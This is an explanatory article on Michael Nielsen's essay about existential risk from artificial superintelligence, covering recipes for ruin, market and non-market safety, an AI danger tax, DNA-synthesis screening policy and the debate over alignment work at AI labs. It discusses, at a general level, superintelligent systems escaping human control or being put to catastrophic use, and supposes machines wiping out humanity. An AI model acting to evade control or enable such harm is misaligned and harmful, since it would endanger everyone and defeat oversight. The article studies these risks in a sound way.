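# Michael Nielsen's "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?"

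## The essay and the change of mind behind it

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* is an essay that Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has spent most of his career trying to make research go faster, published on his website on December 1, 2024. He asks whether someone who thinks science could kill everyone can still be an optimist, and what such a person should work on. His main worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly a machine that can learn nearly any intellectual task and do it far better than people. The essay runs to about thirty thousand words, including its 120 footnotes. Nielsen describes it as informal and discursive, "a report on partial progress", and he wrote it partly to decide what to do with his own life.

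Nielsen writes in *Biographical Background* that in 1992 he became interested in quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do calculations. In 2000 he and Ike Chuang published what became the field's standard textbook. His 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery* argued for open science, the movement to share research freely. He followed it with *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), a free online introduction to the technique behind modern AI. *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023) reports that the book had drawn seven million users by November 2023. Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, say it helped draw them into the field. Nielsen is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a research organization whose motto is "The future, faster."

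### From hope to doubt

When Nielsen was a teenager in the 1980s, many of his teachers expected disaster from nuclear war, acid rain or overpopulation. At about fourteen he read a book on the aftermath of nuclear war and concluded that such a war was likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of the worst predictions had not come true. He had a similar, fainter worry about intelligent machines, which he put aside. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he says that from the 1980s to the late 2010s he hoped smart people would solve the problem and he would never have to think about it.

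Much of Nielsen's work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that he took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. He adds in a footnote that the danger was not his only reason, since he found it concerning but thought it was probably some way off. This is consistent with his textbook from those years, which discusses superintelligence briefly and mentions the risk only in passing.

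Nielsen's doubts grew in the second half of the 2010s. In 2018 he shared a house with the OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman, and watched Radford invent GPT-2, an early large language model. He found the work exciting but kept feeling that its long-run effects might be terrible. He joined a few small AI projects, but found he could not work well on something he had such mixed feelings about.

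ChatGPT and GPT-4 stunned Nielsen, and in 2023 he set aside a few weeks to settle what he thought, which ended up taking months. He wrote up the result, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), as an imaginary interview because an ordinary essay would have implied more confidence than he had. In it he wondered whether, after a career spent speeding up science, he had been playing on the wrong team. He answered "Right now, I think not" in a footnote, adding that society could absorb some acceleration, though probably not as much as superintelligence would bring. By November he was less sure, and he told a workshop in San Francisco that he now doubted a principle he had always held, that science does more good than harm and that people should pursue it aggressively, with limits only on obviously harmful uses. Nielsen later recalled that his instinct in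 mid-2023 was that of a "decelerationist", someone who wants to slow or stop AI.

Most of these dates come from memory, and they do not fit together perfectly. In the 2024 preface, Nielsen writes that his doubts began in the later 2010s, but in the 2023 notes he describes decades of concern that he set aside until the new chatbots made it urgent. Perhaps his early doubts kept him out of AI work but were not strong enough to make him study the question.

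Before writing the essay, Nielsen had considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his neural-network book offline. These responses seemed reflexive to him, and he wanted a general view of how a civilization should handle powerful technology before deciding what to do himself. Notes by his collaborator Andy Matuschak on the ethics of inventing with AI prompted him to start writing.

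### Two pictures of progress

The essay starts from two rough graphs, neither of which plots any data. In the first, two curves spread apart as technology advances. The upper curve represents the good that an ordinary person or small group can do with the technology available to them, and the lower curve, which heads downward, represents the harm. A horizontal line marks the level of harm that would threaten humanity as a whole. Nielsen reasons that as people understand the world better, they build more powerful tools, and more people get access to them. When Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, there was a natural limit to the harm he could do. Nielsen asks what a similar person could do with the tools of a later century. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone in the 1980s and 1990s, and would probably find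 the task far easier today. He emphasizes *ordinary* people because the leaders of nuclear powers have been able to threaten humanity as a whole for decades.

If artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly speeds up science, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner and institutions will have less time to adapt. Nielsen writes that without ASI in prospect, he would probably leave the whole problem to future generations.

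Nielsen argues that we can't simply take the good discoveries and leave the bad ones, because the two are too closely connected. He borrows this point from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to the hydrogen bomb. Experts can't always foresee the danger, either. In 1954 the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of six megatons and got fifteen, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen sees this as a case of excellent scientists missing a deadly possibility that already existed in nature.

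The second picture comes from history. Over the past four centuries individuals have gained enormous power, while violence between people has fallen and most lives have become much safer. Nielsen relies here on the psychologist Steven Pinker's survey of the evidence. He draws another graph, in which a person's *effective* ability to do harm rises and falls but never grows explosively, because norms, laws, empathy and institutions have grown fast enough to offset the more dangerous tools. He half-jokingly calls this the "Kumbaya" picture, and offers a biological precedent in which cells that once competed joined into multicellular organisms.

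The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the most harm that any one person could do and the second is about the harm that people typically suffer. The first can rise while the second falls. A long decline in violence is therefore weak evidence about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, but Nielsen takes it seriously because it shows that societies can get better at protecting themselves. He disagrees with enthusiasts who expect the trend to continue by itself. In his view, safety is something a society supplies, well or badly, and supplying enough of it in a future with ASI will take enormous extra ingenuity.

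### What Nielsen is afraid of

Nielsen defines ASI as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance. The second condition excludes noughts and crosses, while poetry is a borderline case. The definition does not assume that today's language models will lead to ASI. In December 2024, Nielsen guessed that ASI was most likely one to three decades away, but said he held this guess weakly.

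Nielsen uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, also counts disasters that permanently cripple humanity without ending it. Nielsen himself used the term more broadly in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), for a talk in April 2025, as shorthand for catastrophes that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions.

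The central idea is the *recipe for ruin*, a simple, cheap, easily followed way for a person or small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage to humanity. In the 2023 notes Nielsen explained it by asking whether an all-knowing oracle could tell a bright teenager how to destroy the world with $10,000 and a month's work, without arousing suspicion. The question is about physics and existing human abilities, and it makes sense even to someone who doubts that ASI is possible. His fictional model is ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and so freezes the oceans. A real but slower precedent began about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a way to live on sunlight that gave off oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

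Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings. A virus that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield came first. Nielsen therefore singles out *dominant* recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies exist. A cheap method for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface would qualify, though he thinks it implausible. He finds some kind of easily made, self-replicating "grey goo" more plausible. If dominant recipes exist, better defenses will not be enough, and the only protection may be never to develop the science that leads to them.

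Nielsen thinks that recipes for ruin will probably be found one day, and that ASI would speed up their discovery. He takes this as a premise rather than trying to prove it. He has noticed that physicists and chemists tend to find the idea more plausible than economists do, and he attributes the difference to intuitions that take years of training to acquire. The 2023 notes give three reasons why proof is hard to come by. A convincing account of how to end the world would itself be dangerous. A sufficiently convincing warning would change what people do, and so might prevent the outcome. And if a person can describe a route to disaster today, finding it doesn't require a superhuman intelligence. These are fair explanations for the lack of evidence, but they don't replace it, and Nielsen accepts that they would hold just as well if the fears were baseless.

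### Wise and foolish optimism

This line of thought left Nielsen deeply pessimistic for a while. He credits his friend and colleague Catherine Olsson with turning him toward a different question. She had once told him that progress in any endeavor starts from optimistic plans, however bleak the overall situation. So he asked whether a person could believe that an ASI may well discover recipes for ruin, perhaps even dominant ones, and still be an optimist. Nielsen argues that the question matters because optimists are the people with the drive to build the future.

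Nielsen calls optimism *foolish* when it depends on denying the danger, like that of a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. *Wise* optimism means understanding the risk thoroughly and then working to overcome it. For most of his life, he thought accelerating science was the wise course in this sense, but he no longer knows whether it was. The distinction counters the common assumption that anyone who worries about extinction must be a pessimist. It does not settle the argument with people who think the danger is imaginary, since their optimism is foolish only if the danger is real.

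Nielsen is nearly as hard on pessimists. He writes that there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people slide from "I and my friends don't know of a solution" to "there is no solution". The population catastrophe feared in the 1970s did not happen, and treaties dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He retells a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw people building a bridge in New York after he had worked on the atomic bomb and thought they were crazy to bother. Almost forty years later, Feynman was glad they had. But these examples come from a world that survived, and Nielsen himself points out that on at least two occasions a single person's decision averted a full-scale nuclear exchange. The ozone treaties also came about because people took a frightening forecast seriously, so the hubris he objects to is in giving up rather than in warning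 of danger.

Nielsen describes two smaller reversals in the footnotes. He used to be sympathetic to technological determinism, the view that inventions arrive more or less inevitably. He now thinks this holds only for basic ones such as fire and the wheel. Beyond those, there are so many possible technologies that most will never exist, and a society's institutions help determine which ones do. Societies can therefore steer technology, though Nielsen suspects it is easier to hold back a whole line of research than one particular discovery. He also had a lifelong instinct that the cure for a technology's problems is more technology. He now suggests that the answer may sometimes be to accept what we already have, though he has no good test for when.

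By December 2024, Nielsen was less of a decelerationist than he had been eighteen months earlier. He had grown more sympathetic to what he calls *coceleration*, which means developing safety and capabilities together as long as safety stays sufficient. But he saw it only as an option worth working out in detail.

### After the essay

Over the next two years, Nielsen's views hardened most on technical alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their users intend and stay within acceptable bounds. In 2023 he was "genuinely torn" about whether such work helped. The 2024 essay calls it at most a small part of the problem, and says that on its own it would likely make things worse by speeding up AI. In a June 2025 postscript, he wrote that he believed many of the people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he had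 never so desperately hoped to be wrong. He also advised people to work on kinds of safety that the market does not reward, including a pause or slowdown, so his growing interest in coceleration had not led him to oppose slowing down. By February 2026 he was calling the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI an "oxymoron".

The rest of Nielsen's view changed little. He still thinks the deepest danger is the power that knowledge confers, whoever or whatever wields it, though he now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable. "I remain an optimist!" he writes at the end of *Which Future?*, and he repeats the point about hubris. He says many people will think he made a major misjudgment in giving up AI work, and he still has doubts himself. He compares two of his heroes. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that the Nazis were no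 longer pursuing a bomb. John Wheeler, whose brother died in the war in 1944, regretted that the bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right, but not with complete certainty.

In his most recent long essay, *The Unimagined Good* (2026), published on July 31, Nielsen asks where new ideas about right and wrong come from. His main cases are Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who condemned slavery outright in 379, and two Americans, Joyce Roush and Zell Kravinsky, who each gave a kidney to a stranger when few people had done so. Nielsen mentions AI only briefly, as one of several technologies that raise new moral questions, and does not revise his views on its dangers. The essay does connect to his 2024 warning that a society tends to get whatever it rewards with success. He describes the new essay as preparation for another, on what people should count as success.

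## Why markets supply only part of safety, and what Nielsen proposes

Nielsen calls the protection that a society gets from its markets, laws, norms and technologies its *supply of safety*. He acknowledges that the phrase sounds odd and could invite the joke that the computer scientist Alan Kay once made about interfaces, that companies had learned they matter but weren't sure whether to order them by the pound or by the yard. He keeps the term because it lets him ask which institutions produce safety, where they produce too little, and how a society could get more of it without stagnating.

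Nielsen starts from ordinary trade, in which people exchange things freely because both sides expect to gain. If a product hurts its buyers at once, they stop buying it, and the maker has to fix it or go out of business. Rivals learn from what happened. Nielsen calls noticing a harm and correcting its cause a *safety loop*, and in such markets the loop runs fast. Companies often anticipate it and make a product, such as a toaster, safe before they sell any. This is market-supplied safety, and he counts much of the work of making chatbots behave well as an example.

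The loop runs slowly, or not at all, when the harm takes decades to appear, falls on outsiders, spreads thinly over many people or is hard to measure. Asbestos, leaded petrol and fuels that emit carbon dioxide all sold well for a long time. Economists would call most such harms externalities, meaning costs that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. Nielsen thinks that label is too narrow, and added sugar supports his view, since it mainly harms the people who eat it, but slowly and in a way that no single purchase reveals. He also compares collective safety to a public good, like clean air. People enjoy it whether or not they have paid, so nobody has much reason to buy it and markets provide too little.

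*Non-market safety* is safety that no company has a short-term commercial interest in providing. Nielsen's simplest example is seat belts. Many car companies long opposed laws requiring them. But seat belts fit his rule badly. A car crash is immediate and visible, and it often injures the person who bought the car, so the market should have provided them. Perhaps it didn't because people blamed crashes on drivers, whereas they blame a plane crash on the plane or the airline. If so, the market provides safety only when buyers both see the harm and attribute it to the product.

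Societies have often filled such gaps by other means. Nielsen's examples include the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and America's Clean Air Act. He also cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, through building materials, fire codes and alarms. Nielsen thinks these successes show that people respond better the worse they expect a threat to be. This makes ASI safety harder, because people disagree about whether ASI is a threat at all, and some companies have a financial reason to encourage doubt.

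### An alignment problem for civilization

AI researchers usually use "the alignment problem" to mean getting an AI system to do what people want. Nielsen uses the phrase much more broadly to mean "aligning a civilization so it ensures differential technological development, while preserving liberal values". Differential technological development is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The requirement to preserve liberal values rules out a society that survives by taking away people's freedom.

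On this definition, no solution is final, because each new technology changes what people can do to one another, and protection that was enough before may not be enough afterwards. Nielsen applies this even to a world in which machines have wiped out humanity. The machines would still have to avoid being destroyed by one another or by a more powerful newcomer.

Nielsen also describes an Alignment Problem for Individuals, the problem of arranging a society so that people who pursue their own success tend to do good for everyone else. Adam Smith saw that a market can do this. Nielsen thinks AI strains this arrangement, because founding or joining an AI company may make someone rich while leaving civilization worse off.

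Nielsen deliberately leaves the key terms imprecise, including what counts as dangerous and how much safety is sufficient, and expects to refine them by working through cases. Until someone does, the definition can guide work but can't be used to measure how well a society is doing.

### The Comet and the regulators

Nielsen's main example of a market correcting itself is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. In his account, three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets.

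The three break-ups that Nielsen places in the Comet's first year happened over its first two years. The plane began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta exactly a year later, and two more broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. There were also two accidents on take-off, one of them fatal. The original model never returned to airline service, but a redesigned one carried passengers from 1958, when Boeing was about to overtake it.

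In *Which Future?* Nielsen originally blamed the crashes on square windows, whose corners cracked as the cabin expanded and contracted. He added a correction on March 16, 2026, after a reader, Soren Bjornstad, told him this was a myth that came from misreading the accident report. Metal fatigue did destroy the aircraft, and de Havilland did strengthen the cabin and its openings. The error barely affects Nielsen's argument, which depends only on the industry having found and fixed the fault.

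Fear of losing business gave everyone a reason to care why the Comets crashed, but public bodies did much of the work of finding out. After the January 1954 crash, the airline BOAC grounded its Comets, modified them, and resumed flights with the government's approval before anyone knew the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The navy raised wreckage from the seabed, and engineers at a state laboratory in Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until it burst. A public inquiry followed, and its findings were open to de Havilland's competitors.

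Nielsen's remark that markets often have "a regulatory assist" understates the role of regulators in aviation. He reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, and he sees Boeing's billions in losses over the 737 MAX as a sign of safety working well. But much of that loss came from regulators grounding the plane after two crashes had killed 346 people. We can't tell from the fatality figures how much regulators contributed, because manufacturers, airlines and governments all changed together.

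He also recalls asking the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one thing he would change if he could. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this to show how strong the market's demand for safety is in aviation. It also shows that markets stop supplying safety when customers would rather have something else.

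### CFCs and their successors

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither poisonous nor flammable. Nielsen counts this as the market working well, since it removed a danger that customers could see. But CFCs drifted into the upper atmosphere and damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Refrigerator owners could not have noticed this damage. Chemists warned of it in 1974, decades after CFCs went on sale, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

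DuPont, the largest producer, supported the treaty after some hesitation, and other manufacturers followed. Nielsen credits the company with foresight because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. But DuPont cut back that search in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The prospect of regulation gave DuPont a commercial interest in substitutes, and that interest made regulation easier to pass.

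Strictly speaking, the protocol restricted CFCs and left industry to find replacements, though Nielsen writes that it mandated a switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Some replacements still did a little damage to the ozone layer. HFCs do none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and many cause more than a thousand times as much warming as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. Chemical companies with newer refrigerants to sell supported that change too.

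The essay's account stops before the Kigali Amendment, which is a pity, because that sequel best illustrates Nielsen's claim that civilization must solve the Alignment Problem repeatedly. Each new refrigerant solved the previous one's problem but introduced another that was harder to see. The case is less encouraging about dangers that develop quickly, since people had decades to discover what CFCs were doing, and the damage built up gradually enough for a treaty to stop it. The treaty's success also depended on a substitute that did the same job. If the danger of an ASI comes from the same understanding that makes it useful, its makers may have no equivalent substitute.

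### A tax on danger

When markets neglect the harm a product does to third parties, one remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges for that harm so that people buy the product only when its benefit exceeds its full cost to society. Nielsen suggests an AI danger tax on this model. He says the right tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited.

Nielsen acknowledges several problems with the tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but AI systems are more like guns, with many legitimate uses and a few terrible ones. The tax would therefore charge harmless users for what criminals do. His partial answer is that harmless users today help pay for more dangerous future systems and so bear some responsibility. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, because nobody can estimate how much harm an AI system might do. He also expects the industry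 to resist the tax.

Even carbon has proved hard to price. Nielsen gives official estimates of the damage per tonne as roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Much of the variation comes from choices that measurement can't settle, such as whether to count harm outside the United States and how much weight to give future people. He finds the fourfold difference between the two Democrats more striking than the difference between the parties.

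Setting an AI tax would require an estimate of the probability of harm as well as its dollar value. To use an example that is not Nielsen's, suppose a system could cause $10 trillion of damage. If the chance in a given year is one in a million, the annual charge would be the expected harm, $10 million. If the chance is one in a thousand, the charge would be $10 billion. The first charge would be negligible for a large AI company, while the second could make it withdraw a product. Nobody has a way to choose between such probabilities for superintelligence, so the tax would have no defined rate.

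Nielsen responds by proposing to start with narrower harms, such as misinformation or security flaws, and learn from them. A tax on these harms is more plausible because they are easier to observe, but it would leave out the catastrophes that led him to propose the tax. He also wonders whether a randomly chosen jury or a body like the Federal Reserve could adjust the tax rates from time to time.

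Nielsen looks for other ways to change what markets reward, including cryptocurrency researchers' designs for funding public goods and research on how communities manage shared resources. None of these is a worked-out policy, and he presents them as ideas to explore. He has no patience with plans from people who want to abolish capitalism but don't understand what it does for them.

### Watching for danger without tyranny

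Taxes change incentives, but a more direct method is to watch for danger and stop it. Fire alarms and nuclear inspectors do this. So did the neighbors who made a city block safer by their presence, whom the urban writer Jane Jacobs called "eyes on the street". If recipes for ruin exist, someone may have to notice an attempt to use one before it succeeds.

Monitoring people gives the watcher power over them. Nielsen asks whether it could prevent catastrophe and still protect, or even strengthen, liberal values, a possibility he calls *provably beneficial surveillance*. Search warrants and the separation of powers are old attempts to do this. They let a state investigate while limiting what it can do with what it learns. He would extend them with institutions that have a reason to check one another, and with cryptography that makes some abuses technically difficult.

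Nielsen's worked example is the screening of synthetic DNA. A researcher can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by post. As of 2024, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body, made about 80 percent of synthetic DNA. They had voluntarily agreed to compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens, check customers' identities, refuse suspicious orders and report them to the police.

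Screening of this kind works only if the screener can recognize the danger. Nielsen imagines showing the Manhattan Project to a 19th-century general, who could tell from its secrecy and scale that something important was going on but couldn't have guessed what. Similarly, a list of known dangers can't include those nobody has discovered yet. Nielsen concludes that screening is as much a contest as a technical task, and that its success depends on whether defenders learn faster than attackers.

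Defense also creates hazards. A list of the most dangerous organisms would help someone planning an attack, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt has criticized researchers who wanted to publish a ranking of animal viruses by threat. Experts can also misuse their knowledge. After letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the culprit was an army biodefense researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen thinks the case raises the question of whether biodefense does more harm than good, though he doesn't conclude that it does.

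Customers also have reason to worry, because a company's orders can reveal its research plans, and the consortium's members kept records of orders for at least eight years with no duty to encrypt or ever delete them. SecureDNA, a collaboration that has built a free screening system, tries to check an order without reading it. The system scrambles the customer's sequence before it leaves the building. Several servers, each holding only part of a secret key, help turn the scrambled sequence into codes, and a database compares these with codes made in advance from the list of dangerous sequences. A match raises an alarm, but the servers never receive the unscrambled sequence. The list stays hidden from the customer, and trusted experts could add to it without revealing what they added.

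Nielsen describes a further proposal to keep encrypted records of past DNA orders. If a new pathogen appeared, investigators could check whether it matched anything in the records, and an independent authority would hold the key that identified the buyer, much as a judge issues a warrant. Even with these methods, the company that makes the DNA has to know the sequence, and thieves can steal keys or force people to hand them over. Cryptography can also fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet.

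### Screening rules in late 2026

Since Nielsen wrote, the United States has moved from voluntary toward mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* sets out the health department's older guidance, which only recommends that suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers (machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory) check sequences and customers. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, NSTM-6, to replace a 2024 framework.

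In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the change. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock attacks. These tests are close to the adversarial checking that Nielsen wants, although assigning them to NIST also puts a good deal of responsibility in one agency.

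The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. In November 2026 CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still advised research organizations to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money, and a later president could revise it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market.

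This is very close to the undersupply Nielsen describes. NTI points out that, according to the policy's own preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Major American suppliers now want a law that covers everyone, because a firm that already pays for screening gains if its rivals have to pay too. Their position resembles DuPont's. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees industry support as one source of political momentum but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

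Europe has taken a different approach. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on sellers of sensitive products, including synthetic DNA, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

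Screening is still incomplete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is harder than Nielsen's figure of 80 percent makes it seem, because his figure is a share of DNA, while theirs is a share of suppliers, many of which are small. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get.

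### A last resort

Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always ends in tyranny. Historical examples support them, from Stalin's purges to the East German Stasi, and he quotes a third-century BCE Chinese philosopher who recommended surveillance to rulers for that reason. Nielsen replies that the objection can't apply to provably beneficial surveillance, because surveillance that led to tyranny would not qualify.

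That is true by definition, but it doesn't answer the critics, who claim that nothing will ever meet the definition. Nielsen's better argument is that the instinctive refusal of surveillance protects people from overreach but has also discouraged research into monitoring that respects them. In 2026 he wrote that societies were sliding into surveillance anyway, one crisis at a time, often under rules designed by the police or other powerful bodies. Asked whether a provably beneficial version is possible, he answered, "Not with current understanding."

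DNA screening is also a favorable case because a limited number of suppliers ship a physical product, and most customers lose little if someone checks their orders. Watching for every possible misuse of an ASI could mean watching what people read, write and compute, where privacy matters far more. Nielsen argues that without privacy there would have been no Galileo, Rachel Carson or Martin Luther King, and that people with the least power need it most.

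Nielsen found the part of the essay on surveillance the most unpleasant to write, and he calls the idea a last resort. He still thinks any long-run solution will probably need more and better surveillance than exists today. He fears a choice between a totalitarian state and recipes for ruin that nobody can defend against, and he wants people to start looking for a third option before they need one.

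## Whether alignment work and AI companies make the world safer

Many people who fear superintelligence work on technical alignment, often at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Nielsen thinks this work may be adding to the danger. This is his most contentious claim, because he directs it at people who share his fears.

Nielsen compares an aligned system to a car that goes where the driver steers it and isn't too loud or dirty. Obeying the user can conflict with respecting society's limits, since a user may want something terrible.

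Nielsen begins by arguing that research meant to make AI safe also sped up its development, because it made chatbots easier to sell. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it soon picked up racial slurs and Holocaust denial from users. He thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of making chatbots behave. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training then favors the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017, began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Customers, governments and the press liked the more polite chatbot, and its success helped set off a race among AI companies.

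Nielsen then argues that even if some AI systems are well behaved, others won't be. GPT-3 seemed huge and expensive in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. Know-how also spreads between AI companies, because California law lets researchers leave for a rival, and in San Francisco many of them live together, date and attend the same parties. Nielsen jokingly calls the group "OpenAnthropicMind". He expects that a ban on open models would delay such systems only briefly, and he weakly believes that open models improve safety on balance, because outsiders can search them for problems.

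Some groups will also want different limits, or none. Nielsen doubts that armies will accept a system that hides dangerous truths from them. He adds that an unrestricted system is easier to build than an aligned one, because understanding reality is a clear target, while acceptable behavior depends on shifting opinion.

Finally, Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power a system confers, whoever holds it. A perfectly obedient ASI could do enormous harm if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He concludes that even a complete solution to technical alignment might leave humanity facing extinction, unless protection outside the systems improves about as fast. He later compared aligning an ASI to trying to prevent fires by making matches "safe", when people rely far more on fire codes and alarms than on the design of matches.

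Technical alignment alone is not enough if unaligned versions of AI will follow and power itself is the danger. The claim that alignment work makes things worse is harder to support. It requires that the harm from powerful AI arriving sooner outweigh the benefit of being less likely to lose control of it, and Nielsen doesn't estimate either.

### Who gets hired

Nielsen doesn't accuse safety researchers at the companies of bad faith. In a footnote, he imagines 10,000 people working sincerely on AI safety, of whom 1,000 happen to do work that suits the companies. The companies hire 300 people, all from that 1,000, so every safety researcher they employ does work that suits the companies, though only a tenth of the field does. The other 9,000 struggle for money and time, and newcomers drift toward the topics that lead to jobs.

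Selective hiring is a good explanation of how a company can end up with experts who agree, without any of them changing their views to please an employer. Their agreement is weak evidence that they chose the best research, since the companies would have hired people who agreed whether or not it was the best. Nielsen has heard people at the major companies say that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. He compares them to the officials Daniel Ellsberg described, who had access to secrets and eventually couldn't learn from anyone who didn't.

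But the model doesn't show that the 300 are doing useless or harmful work. Research can suit a company and also prevent disasters, as aviation safety research does. Nielsen adds that work that appeals to the companies may well damage non-market safety, but the support for that conclusion comes from his argument about acceleration, not from the hiring numbers.

He also expects selection among the companies, with the fastest-growing ones dominating in the long run. These companies will support safety when it helps growth and tend to suppress it when it doesn't, whatever their leaders intend. Nielsen recalls an acquaintance in the late 1990s who said he was against smoking but worked for a small mail-order cigarette company in Santa Fe. The company sent a congratulatory hamper to customers who canceled an order because they had quit. Nielsen believes a tobacco giant later bought the company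 and doubts that the hampers continued.

### The case for doing the work

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI. He guessed that his work there from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought other methods worked nearly as well, such as training a model to imitate good conversations. He also thought someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

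One critic replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He added that giving every important event in AI that much credit would add up to far more progress than had occurred.

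We can't know what would have happened without RLHF, but Christiano has the stronger argument because ChatGPT's success had several causes. However, his estimate of a few days' acceleration covers only his own work. Nielsen is worried about the whole field, where many small accelerations could add up.

Christiano also claimed large benefits for RLHF. Researchers hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves, for instance by having two AI systems debate while a person judges. Such schemes use much of the same machinery as RLHF, and he thought it was hard to work on the difficult problems before someone had built the basic version. He warned that holding back could backfire, because people who underestimate AI for longer will scale it up more abruptly when they find out what it can do. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close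 to being dangerous. He wanted alignment researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, and he didn't defend everything called alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more recent case for working inside a lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway, to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. He fits poorly with Nielsen's picture of insiders who don't see the larger danger, though an employee who sees the danger can still help bring it closer.

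Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". In his June 2025 postscript, he imagines an excellent swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics and decides to strengthen her weak arms. Stronger arms help up to a point, but if she thinks of nothing else, she will turn into a weightlifter and probably won't win a swimming medal. Similarly, Nielsen argues, alignment serves the larger goal of making ASI safe, and people can damage that goal by treating alignment as the whole of it.

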